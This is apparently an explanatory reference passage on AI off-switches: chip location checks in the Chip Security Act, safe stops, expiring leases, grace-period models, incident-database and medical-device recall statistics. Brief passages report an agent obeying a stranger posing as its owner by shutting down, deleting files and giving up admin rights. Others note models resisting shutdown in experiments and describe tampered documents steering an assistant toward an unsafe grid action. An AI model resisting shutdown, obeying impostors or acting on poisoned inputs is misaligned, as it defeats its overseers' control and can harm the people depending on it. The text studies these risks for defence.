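A long-running dispute over Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, is also about adding a switch where none exists. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned the company on 31 July 2025 over fears that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. Within a week, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a denial. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) described the denial as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public.

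In that statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that NVIDIA's chips had no kill switches and should never have any. The chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Reber also rejected some people's suggestion that the remote wipe on a stolen phone could serve as a model, saying that this was optional software under the user's control.

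Nvidia also had a commercial reason for its denial, because it had sales in China to protect. The argument is still sound against a permanent switch that the owner can't remove, like the expiring licences in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It is much weaker against software that the owner controls, which Nvidia recommends for monitoring and repairing its chips. Reber also treated kill switches and secret back doors as nearly the same thing. A switch that Congress required would not be secret, though it could still be a single point of failure.

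Critics have in mind the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The bill never quite mandated a kill switch for chips, although CyberScoop says it does, but its original text gave critics some reason to worry. That text, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), required the Commerce Department to assess within a year whether chips needed further security mechanisms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that these could include ways to slow a chip down or shut it off.

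Later drafts are milder. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarises the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. Under that version, exporters might have to use on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a newer text to the annual defence bill. It would require a way to verify that nobody has diverted exported data-centre chips to a forbidden destination. Inspectors could count the chips where they are installed, or a trusted company could attest that none are missing.

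The chip could also answer a signal, or ping, from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the ping, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the method, stresses that such software couldn't slow or disable a chip, which would keep working normally even if someone moved it. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could require a report when a check fails, after allowing reasonable time to repair the mechanism.

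The Act also leaves out chips in the United States and chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so most of the scanners, radar sets and cars on Nvidia's list would fall outside it. A foreign hospital that rents AI from a local data centre could still depend on chips that the Act covers.

People also disagree about whether the location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

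Congress may settle the matter soon. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, listed the Act among three chip bills likely to go into the Senate's defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for chip measures that committee members want in the final bill.

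The June text says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing means limiting where a device will work.) But it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring one. Within two years, Commerce would have to start assessing "enhanced" mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and consider whether they created new vulnerabilities. It could later require these mechanisms on newly exported chips. A future Commerce secretary could argue that the law allows the department to require a kill switch, even though it doesn't direct the department to do so. Congress could close that gap by prohibiting Commerce from requiring a kill switch under the Act, and the location checks would work just as well.

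## The case for local stops, expiring permissions and fallbacks

Safety engineers tend to start with the condition a machine will be in after it stops, because a stop is safe only if that condition is safe. Supporters and opponents of remote off switches mostly argue instead about who should control the switch.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope in Quebec, about seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes, which need a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Following the railway's instructions, firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers. Shutting down the locomotive made sense for the fire, but it let the air pressure leak away, and just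 before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that the rules introduced afterwards dealt with how to secure a stopped train.

People who want the operator to control the off switch apply the same thinking to AI. They argue that before anyone shuts down a system that produces a ward's medicine lists, someone should have decided what the pharmacists will use as soon as it stops.

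### Four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stops into four kinds, using an escalator, a process plant, a railway and AI agents as examples.

Escalators are an easy case for local stops, because anyone can see the danger and a stationary staircase is harmless. Even so, the emergency button can throw riders off their feet because it halts the steps at once, whereas a routine stop slows them gently. Washington's transit authority didn't publicize its buttons, for fear of pranksters, until an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. After the man who fell on the escalator near Boston died in March 2026, the transit authority there ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove much, but it suggests that people need to be familiar with a local stop for it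 to be useful.

A refinery or chemical plant holds material under heat and pressure, so a sudden loss of power can cause an explosion or toxic leak. Engineers therefore plan a shutdown sequence in advance. When a sensor reading crosses a threshold, an automatic system closes valves in a set order and brings the plant to a safe state. It usually does the same if it loses power or its signal. This fail-closed design works because the engineers have already given the plant a safe state to go to, which a program that provides medicine lists often lacks.

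A safety system on site can fail too. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Attackers had designed it to reprogram the plant's safety shutdown controllers. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, the alarms sounded, but staff attributed the high pressure to water in the pipes. A release of toxic gas killed four workers.

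On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the train behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Today, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get out. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage. The alarm worked, but they got no response to tell them so and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track.

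Regulators have learned to write stop orders that allow for cases where stopping immediately would be dangerous. When the US grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the order took effect immediately, but planes already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing. An order to stop a fleet of driverless cars would similarly need to let any car on a level crossing clear the tracks first.

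AI agents combine these difficulties. Perez lists six places where someone could halt one: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Several firms usually control these places, and an agent halted at one may carry on at another. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order drugs. If the developer stops the model, the hospital's program may still send the orders in its queue, and the wholesaler will deliver the orders it has already accepted. If the hospital cuts the agent off from the wholesaler's website, the agent may try to order by email. Halting the agent at any of the six places also cannot undo a dose that a nurse has already given.

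An agent may also resist a stop or obey one too readily. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the name of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. Stop orders therefore need a signature, and the agent should have no access to the equipment that checks the signature and carries out the order.

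### Stopping and overriding on site

Perez wants the law to require physical equipment controlled by an agent to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or training. In one of the scenarios behind this proposal, an agent lets an internet-connected oven overheat while only a child is in the room. The child has no account, so they couldn't use a stop that required logging in. The control would have to start a safe stop. For example, a delivery robot on a road would have to reach the kerb before its power went off.

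A button of this kind helps only when someone nearby can see the danger and stopping the machine will end it. It would do little about the missing decimal points, because staff might not spot the pattern, and pressing the button in one hospital would leave the program running in others. People would also press it for no good reason. The English train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018.

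A local override lets the operator keep a system running after a remote stop order. A full override could keep a faulty program running, but a narrower one could just delay the stop. When a stop order arrived, the device would check the signature and show the reason to the pharmacist on duty, who could postpone the stop once, for up to an hour, while staff printed the current lists. Patients would face up to another hour of wrong doses if the order was justified. If it was forged, the ward would still lose the system, but staff would have the printed lists. The developer could disallow the delay for the most dangerous faults, but an intruder with the developer's signing key could do the same.

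### Doing less, or going back a version

Often the system doesn't have to stop completely. In *SoK* (2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommend "bounded deployment" for AI in critical infrastructure. The operator gives the system narrow permissions, controls its access to outside tools, requires human approval at set points and keeps a way to undo its changes. They stress that infrastructure has to run continuously, which much research on AI security ignores.

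A further option is reduced function, in which the riskiest functions stop and the rest continue if the link fails or an alarm goes off. The medicine program would still list the drugs, but it would leave out their doses and print a warning on every page. The US road safety agency did something similar in December 2023, when it recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions without taking any cars off the road.

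This fails if the fault is in a function that keeps running, for example if the program also mixes up drug names. Staff may also make mistakes when they replace the missing information themselves. A nurse used to seeing a dose beside every drug may supply one from memory.

Human approval can also fail. In an electricity grid example from Thapa and colleagues, an attacker tampers with documents that an AI assistant reads, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alerts may well approve it, since it seems to follow procedure. A second approver would help only by checking something the first had not.

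Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, takes more preparation. Someone has to keep the old version, confirm that it can still read current patient records, and measure how long the change takes. In its 2022 internal standard, Microsoft asks developers to describe a rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint, according to Perez. After the change, staff have to find and correct the faulty version's errors, because the old version will treat a wrong dose in a patient's file as correct. Rollback may also reopen security holes that the newer version had closed.

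Perez notes that the text of the AI Kill Switch Act lists moving a dependent operation to "a backup system or an earlier version" among the measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring. The sponsors' summary of the bill doesn't mention rollback.

Some damage cannot be rolled back, so Perez would delay the irreversible effects of certain instructions. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a deleted file would stay recoverable for a while. The delay helps only if someone is watching during it. Perez allows exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous, as with an urgent drug.

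### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission lapses without any message, so it can stop a system that a stop order fails to reach. Computer scientists have studied such permissions, which they call leases, since 1989.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses a more modest problem. Workstations kept their own copies of files from a central server, and the server had to avoid changing a file while a workstation was relying on an old copy. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a program and receives a 10-second lease on it. During those 10 seconds, it can use its own copy without checking with the server. If someone wants to install a new version before the lease expires, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one doesn't reply, the server waits for the lease to run out. It can then go ahead without a reply, because the workstation is no longer relying on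 the old copy.

A developer that recalls a medicine program would like to be certain that even the copies it can't reach have stopped. A hospital's device might hold a signed permission valid for 12 hours and request a new one every hour. If the link broke, the device would have a grace period of between 11 and 12 hours. If the link came back in that time, the device would renew its permission without anyone on the ward noticing. Otherwise it would warn the staff as the deadline approached and then stop, so the developer would know that it had stopped by the deadline, even without being able to reach it.

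A device with a lease of zero must check for permission before every job, so it stops as soon as the link fails, while a device with an infinite lease can run indefinitely. Gray and Cheriton describe how the Andrew file system moved from the first extreme to the second. The prototype checked so often that it overloaded its servers. The revised version relied on its cached copies until the server notified it of a change, so a workstation that lost contact could keep using outdated files. Gray and Cheriton calculated that, in a system like the one they had measured, a 10-second lease would need only about 4.5% more server traffic than an infinite one. *LeaseGuard* (2025) reports that databases such as Spanner and CockroachDB now use leases.

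Ten seconds would be far too short for a hospital's permission, because the ward loses its lists if the permission expires during an outage. A workstation whose file lease expires can normally renew it in a fraction of a second.

Leases also depend on accurate clocks. If the hospital's clock runs slow, its device carries on after the developer believes it has stopped. Gray and Cheriton were worried about faulty clocks, but a thief or a stubborn operator could also set the clock back on purpose. Some proposals for AI chips would limit the amount of work instead of the time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets a new licence. A work limit leaves no clock to set back, but a busy system uses up its licence sooner.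 If a hospital lost its link on the day of a major train crash, the extra work would shorten its grace period when it needed a long one.

Renewal doesn't have to come over the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests delivering licences on a physical drive, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds satellite links. Either method would help a hospital whose internet cable had been cut, but not one whose supplier refused to sign the renewal. Perez observes that a system of renewals is only as good as the decision to renew and the evidence behind it.

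### Approval by several parties

If one company issues every permission, it is a single point of failure, and it can lose control of all its customers' systems to one thief or court order. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests keys that work only when several independent parties cooperate. It also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so a stolen key affects only one batch.

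Suppose five bodies hold the keys and any three of them can renew a hospital's permission. The hospital then keeps its system even if two of them refuse or are offline. But if only one body sees a real danger, it can't stop the system unless the design lets any one of them order a short pause while the others decide. The arrangement also protects less than it appears to if three of the five rent servers from the same cloud company or answer to the same government.

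Each extra approval also takes time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied methods from aviation and other high-risk industries to an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents internally. They found that delays in monitoring and intervention could make otherwise sound control measures ineffective. They could identify someone with authority to expand a deployment from real companies' published safety frameworks, but nobody with authority to cut it back. A hospital should decide who holds each authority before an emergency, including who can act overnight.

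Shared approval is also useful when a fallback takes over, because the main system may still be running. If both sent orders to the same drug cabinet, a patient could get a dose twice. *PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) describes how a group of computers can give one machine at a time a lease, which is a temporary right to act. The machine first checks with the group whether another machine holds a live lease. If a majority report none, it requests that they record it as the holder, and it can act once a majority have confirmed. Any two majorities share at least one member, which rejects a second machine until the first lease has expired.

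The clocks in the group don't have to show the same time, but they have to run at nearly the same speed. If each might be 1% fast or slow, the group has to wait about 24 and a half hours before treating a 24-hour lease as over. The rules are easy to get wrong. In the 2012 version, which two database products used, one machine could overwrite another's live lease, and a restart at the wrong moment could leave two machines with the right to act. Trencséni found these faults by using software to search through possible sequences of events. It seems sensible to do the same before a ward depends on such a system.

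### How long the grace period should last

A small model shows what the length of the grace period depends on. The model is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let *T* be the number of hours for which a system keeps running after it loses contact. The other quantities are:

- *r*, the number of justified revocations a year that take effect only when the permission expires, because the stop order can't get through
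- *h*, the harm from each hour that a revoked system runs on
- *f*, the number of link failures a year
- *c*, the harm from each hour without service
- *m*, the average length of a link failure in hours

The yearly loss is

*L*(*T*) = *r·h·T* + *f·c·m*·exp(−*T*/*m*)

The first term is the harm from revoked systems, each of which keeps running for *T* hours. The second is the harm from link failures that outlast the grace period. Under the model's assumption that the lengths of link failures follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a failure lasts longer than *T* hours is exp(−*T*/*m*). A failure that does so continues for another *m* hours on average.

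An extra hour of grace adds *rh* to the yearly loss and saves *fc*·exp(−*T*/*m*). The two balance at

*T* = *m* · ln(*fc*/*rh*)

provided that *fc* is larger than *rh*. If it isn't, the best grace period is zero.

Suppose the hospital's link fails twice a year for 4 hours on average, and each hour without the lists does 10 units of harm. Once in 20 years, on average, the developer has to revoke the system but can't reach it (*r* = 0.05), and each hour the system keeps running does 100 units of harm. Then *fc* is 20, *rh* is 5, and the best grace period is 4 × ln 4, or about 5.5 hours. Now suppose a practised fallback reduces the harm of an hour without the system from 10 units to 2.

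| Grace period | Yearly loss without a fallback | Yearly loss with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 16 |
| 5.5 hours | 48 | 32 |
| 24 hours | 120 | 120 |

A full-day grace period is worse here than none. The fallback helps far more than even the best possible grace period. Once the hospital has a fallback, the system should stop as soon as it loses contact, and keeping the old 5.5-hour grace period would double the loss. This comparison leaves out the staff time and regular drills that the fallback requires.

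The best grace period without a fallback depends heavily on *r*, the rate at which the developer fails to get an urgent stop order through, which nobody knows well. It is about 12 hours if this happens once a century, and zero if it happens once in five years. An attacker who can both corrupt the system and block its link makes *r* larger, which is a reason to keep the grace period short on systems that attackers are likely to target.

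### Outages that last for weeks

In the model, a cable breaks and someone repairs it within hours. A supplier's decision or a government order can last much longer. After the US order of 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the more widely available of the two AI models, and didn't restore it worldwide until 1 July, as Perez recounts. In a shutdown of that length (19 days, or 456 hours), the hospital would lose 4,560 units at 10 units an hour. A grace period of 5.5 hours would save 55 of them, or about 1%.

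A grace period of 19 days would cover the whole shutdown, but it would also let a dangerous system run for 19 days after its recall. In the model, that adds 2,280 units to the average yearly loss, so the grace period would be worthwhile only if such shutdowns came more often than about once every two years. Even then it might not work, because a supplier or government that wants to cut the hospital off can send a stop order, which takes effect at once. A fallback helps for as long as the shutdown lasts. At 2 units an hour, the loss over 19 days would be 912 units, although exhausted staff might make more mistakes by the second week.

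Perez would shorten some of these shutdowns by making emergency government orders expire too. An order would lapse after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and it would have to include the steps the company must take before restarting the system.

Accidental outages can also last much longer than the model assumes. Under an exponential distribution, a link that has been down for two days will be back in another four hours on average, which is implausible. Suppose instead that 95% of failures last 2 hours on average and the other 5% last 42 hours. The overall average is still 4 hours, but the rare long failures now account for about half the lost time. The best grace period falls to about 3 hours, and the yearly loss at that setting rises from 48 to 63. With the fallback and no grace period, the loss is 16 under either distribution.

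If the same outage hits every hospital in a region, each lost hour does more harm, because the neighbours can't take patients. If *c* triples to 30, the best grace period without a fallback rises to about 10 hours. The developer could also give neighbouring hospitals permissions of different lengths, so they don't all lose their lists in the same hour. None of this helps if the fallback fails along with the main system. A hospital that keeps its backup with the same cloud company may plan for 2 units of harm an hour but suffer 10.

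### Backups that need no AI

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a minimum service while their AI is down. Perez finds no such duty in existing law on business continuity. The minimum would be well below normal service but enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies, and each sector would have its own rules for the level.

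On the ward, the program could print every patient's list every six hours and save a copy on a computer it can't alter. If the program stopped, nurses would work from the last printout, and a pharmacist would check any changes by hand, starting with drugs such as insulin, where a mistake can kill quickly. The printout might be six hours out of date and would contain any error the program had already made. The fallback also works only if the hospital still has enough pharmacists and they haven't lost the skill through lack of practice. Perez recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and testing whether staff can restore them, since an untested copy may be unreadable.

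A driverless car needs less from its fallback. A simple onboard program that can steer to the side of the road is enough, as long as there is somewhere to pull over and someone comes to collect the passengers.

Water is a harder case because halting an AI agent may not restore the supply immediately. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants would take days to recover after the agent was halted. Something similar happened without AI in early September 2026, when a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. Stored water would help in either case, so a utility can justify paying for a reserve even if it thinks an AI shutdown is unlikely.

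Operators have a practical reason to start preparing now, because a hospital, for example, can't hire and train pharmacists in the hour after a shutdown order arrives. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) reports that members of Congress introduced two more bills on controlling AI in September 2026, and urges organisations to plan for a shutdown.

### An open-weight model as the fallback

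A hospital could instead keep an open-weight model on its own server, and no supplier could recall it. Hugging Face's investigators relied on an open-weight model in July when commercial models blocked their requests.

The quality of open-weight models is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The best ones are now only months behind the best closed models, so a hospital that was satisfied with a closed model a year ago could probably find an open one that does the job today. Picking out drug names and doses from doctors' notes doesn't require the newest model, but defending a network against attackers who use the newest models may, and a few months could matter a great deal there. The largest open-weight models also need expensive servers, and a hospital that can afford to run only a small model will be further behind.

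The practical work is probably the bigger hurdle, because the hospital has to connect the model to its patient records and test it on its own doctors' notes long before an emergency. It could then run the local model every day on a sample of the notes the main system processes and have a pharmacist review every disagreement. This would keep the fallback working and might also catch the missing decimal points. If the local model reads 2.5 milligrams where the main system reads 25, the hospital has evidence that it would otherwise have to get from the developer.

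A local model has its own risks. The hospital has to track known faults and install the fixes itself. Both models may misread an abbreviation in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the error. An intruder who locks the hospital's servers will also disable the local model running on them, so the ward still needs its printed lists.

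## Whether remote revocation stops harm in time

A good fallback limits the harm from a shutdown, but not the harm a faulty system causes beforehand. That earlier harm depends on how long it takes for someone to notice the fault, for someone with authority to decide on a stop, and for the stop to take effect on every running copy.

Suppose a fault does harm at a steady rate and would otherwise last *F* hours. If the three delays last *a*, *b* and *k* hours, the share of the harm that the stop prevents (the *e* in the earlier calculation about a legal duty) is

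*e* = 1 − (*a* + *b* + *k*)/*F*

or zero if the delays together outlast the fault. Say the missing decimal points would go on for 72 hours without a central stop. The developer takes 10 hours to see a pattern in the hospitals' complaints, an hour to decide, and half a minute to halt the program. The stop then prevents about 85% of the harm. An instant halt would make no noticeable difference, but spotting the pattern in 5 hours would raise the share to 92%. At the other extreme, a car that fails to see a lorry across the road does all its harm within seconds, and no remote switch holder can help.

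### How often anyone stopped the system

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, for cases in which the AI system was stopped. The May 2026 version holds 1,480 incidents dating from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports, then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

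In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in real time | 32 |

The 80% figure is weaker evidence against remote revocation than it seems. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruises, and resumed its patrol once its path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop. The database also contains mostly things that went wrong. If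 a developer quietly withdraws a faulty model before it hurts anyone, journalists may have nothing to report.

Perez did not measure how long each stop took. The study counts Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay within a day as a stop. It also counts a 2019 Australian court ruling that set aside a debt raised by the government's automated "robodebt" system, although the government had already stopped raising debts that way by then. The study therefore gives a rough idea of how often people stop harmful AI, but it can't show how often they do so in time.

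### Missing authority or missing technology

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez attributes its absence to a lack of legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and a lack of technology in 126. The models classed no incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

A system can stay in use despite evidence of harm if no institution orders it shut down. US courts used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, in bail and sentencing for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial bias. Switching it off would have been technically easy, but the courts that heard challenges let its use continue, and no other institution stopped it.

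The result reverses for physical harms. Technology was missing in 51 of 64 such cases, and in 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, which include self-driving cars and patrolling robots. These figures matter most for vehicles and hospitals, but they don't necessarily mean the systems needed an off switch. In a fatal crash in 2016, the cameras of a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The missing technology was a way to detect the hazard in real time. A remote switch would not have helped, because nobody at Tesla knew the car was about to crash.

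Another 18 of the 51 cases involve chatbots, and in most of them users harmed themselves or followed bad medical advice. Stopping the chatbot in time would again have required someone or something to recognise the danger during the conversation. Perez concludes that the law should require companies to keep the ability to stop physical and agentic systems. That would help with a robot that keeps misbehaving for hours, but in many of these incidents a shutdown would not have helped without better detection.

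People stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for the rest. The difference remains after allowing for the type of harm. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or those machines may be more dangerous, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but Perez found a system resisting a stop in only two of the 1,213 incidents.

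### How solid the numbers are

The finding that nothing stopped the system in 80% of incidents holds up well as a description of the database. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in also 80% of incidents. Perez settled most of the disagreements against the article's own argument, and settling them the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%. That share is 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout. Two models can make the same mistake, though. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen because they were hard or serious, and changed the coding of five.

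The split between authority and technology is much less reliable. The models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. In 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, they disagreed about whether one had been available but unused or had been missing. If an operator could have shut down its own system but no law required it to, either answer is reasonable.

A coding rule also inflates the legal share. Perez told the models to classify deepfakes and other AI-made content that spreads on platforms as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that no software can reliably catch such content in advance would call many of the same cases technical. Perez tested the rule's effect by recoding the 78 cases it had settled after the models disagreed. The legal share fell from 80% to 77% when those cases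 counted as unused stops, and to 68% when they counted as technical gaps.

That test reverses only some of the affected cases. Claude cited the rule in its reasons for 331 of the 506 legal gaps. Removing all 331 from the count would leave a legal share of 58%, and counting them as technical would leave 28%. Both figures are extremes, since some of the 331 would probably be legal gaps even without the rule, but they make it hard to rely on the claim that authority is usually what's missing. The rule matters much less for physical harms, but that comparison has few cases and Perez didn't plan it in advance.

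### Four stops compared

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had complained of too many alerts since COVID-19 patients began to arrive. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Alerts across the 24 hospitals rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients setting off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

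Some of the alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the patients who remained were sicker. Wong and colleagues didn't test the alerts' accuracy. Michigan didn't need to know it before acting, because too many alerts can disrupt nurses' work even if each one is correct.

This was a local stop, and the people who noticed the problem worked for the hospital that controlled the switch. The stop came three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient, but the problem built up gradually. Across the 24 hospitals, only 11% of patients had alerts after one week and 15% after two. Losing the alerts probably did little harm, since according to Wong and colleagues, nobody had shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improved patients' outcomes. They don't report what Michigan used instead, but staff could still look for sepsis themselves.

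A remote stop by the maker would have been less selective than a local one. Alerting generally rose in the larger hospitals but varied among the smaller ones, so some hospitals would have lost a program that was causing them no trouble. Hospitals still needed a local switch after the pandemic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test of the program's second version on 227,091 hospital stays. That version still produced many alerts, a large share of them false, and the paper recommends that hospitals set up ways to silence them.

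| Stop | Who acted | Remote or local | How fast | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot, 2016 | Microsoft | Remote | 16 hours after launch | Nothing, and nobody needed it |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | US aviation regulator | Order that airlines carried out | After a second fatal crash | Other aircraft, or cancelled flights |
| Sepsis alerts, 2020 | The hospital | Local | 3–4 weeks after its first COVID-19 patient | Staff could still check for sepsis |
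| Fable 5 model, 2026 | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Remote | 3 days after public release | Other companies' models |

The grounding of the 737 MAX shows how much the first two delays matter. Flight-control software had contributed to both crashes. The regulator grounded the plane on preliminary evidence, before investigators had finished, but still too late to prevent the second crash.

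Perez cites an Axios report that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, so in this case all three delays were short. It is unclear whether the shutdown prevented any harm. The government pointed to a way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific finding, and Anthropic replied that nobody had shown any harm and that other public models could do much the same. If Anthropic was right, anyone planning an attack could have switched to another model. The shutdown also forced customers who had built Fable 5 into their products to find a replacement that day.

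Tesla avoided that problem in its December 2023 recall by restricting Autosteer remotely. Such a restriction hardly needs a fallback because the driver is already at the wheel, but a driverless robotaxi would need one.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has a longer record of withdrawing faulty products, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes device recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of November 2024, 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had cleared for sale, or 6.3%, had been recalled. Many had been recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recalls.

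The timing of the recalls supports the view that tests before release miss faults. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. That route doesn't require makers to try a device on patients first. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, perhaps because investors press them to launch early.

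When the study ended, 108 of the recalls (59.3%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. A maker may send a fix, or tell hospitals to stop using the device, long before the FDA closes the file, so an unresolved recall doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals were still using a dangerous device. But the figures do suggest that resolving a recall takes longer than announcing it.

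Whether a remote stop helps depends on the cause of the recall as much as on the timing. A remote stop suits the 109 recalls caused by diagnostic or measurement errors well, because a confident wrong answer can be worse than none. Another 44 recalls, covering about 756,000 units, involved devices that worked late or not at all. Shutting down one of these devices would only remove whatever function remained. The hospital needs a repair and, until then, a fallback.

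Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days from approval to recall. That interval may include time when a device worked well, such as 450 days before an update broke it, so it does not show how long the harm lasted. To judge whether revocation stops harm in time, we would need the time from the first sign of a fault to the moment hospitals stopped using the device, which the study did not measure.

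Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of problem reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search by product name may have missed some reports. If it didn't, a regulator relying on these sources would have had no warning of faults in about half the devices later recalled, and the makers must have learned of those faults in some other way. That fits the argument that the developer is often the first to see a pattern.

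The best evidence for remote control may be missing from these records. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers hadn't labelled as recalls, so a company that corrected an error in every copy within a day of spotting it might not appear at all. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 2.1% of software-only products, against 12.1% of those that combined software with equipment. Updates not labelled as recalls could explain part of that gap, though products with equipment also have more ways to fail.

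Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies further evidence. Makers that never did the promised study would then lose their clearance. But the clearance would expire for the whole product, so every hospital using it would face the same deadline, and the FDA would need to warn them months ahead.

### Systems that keep running elsewhere

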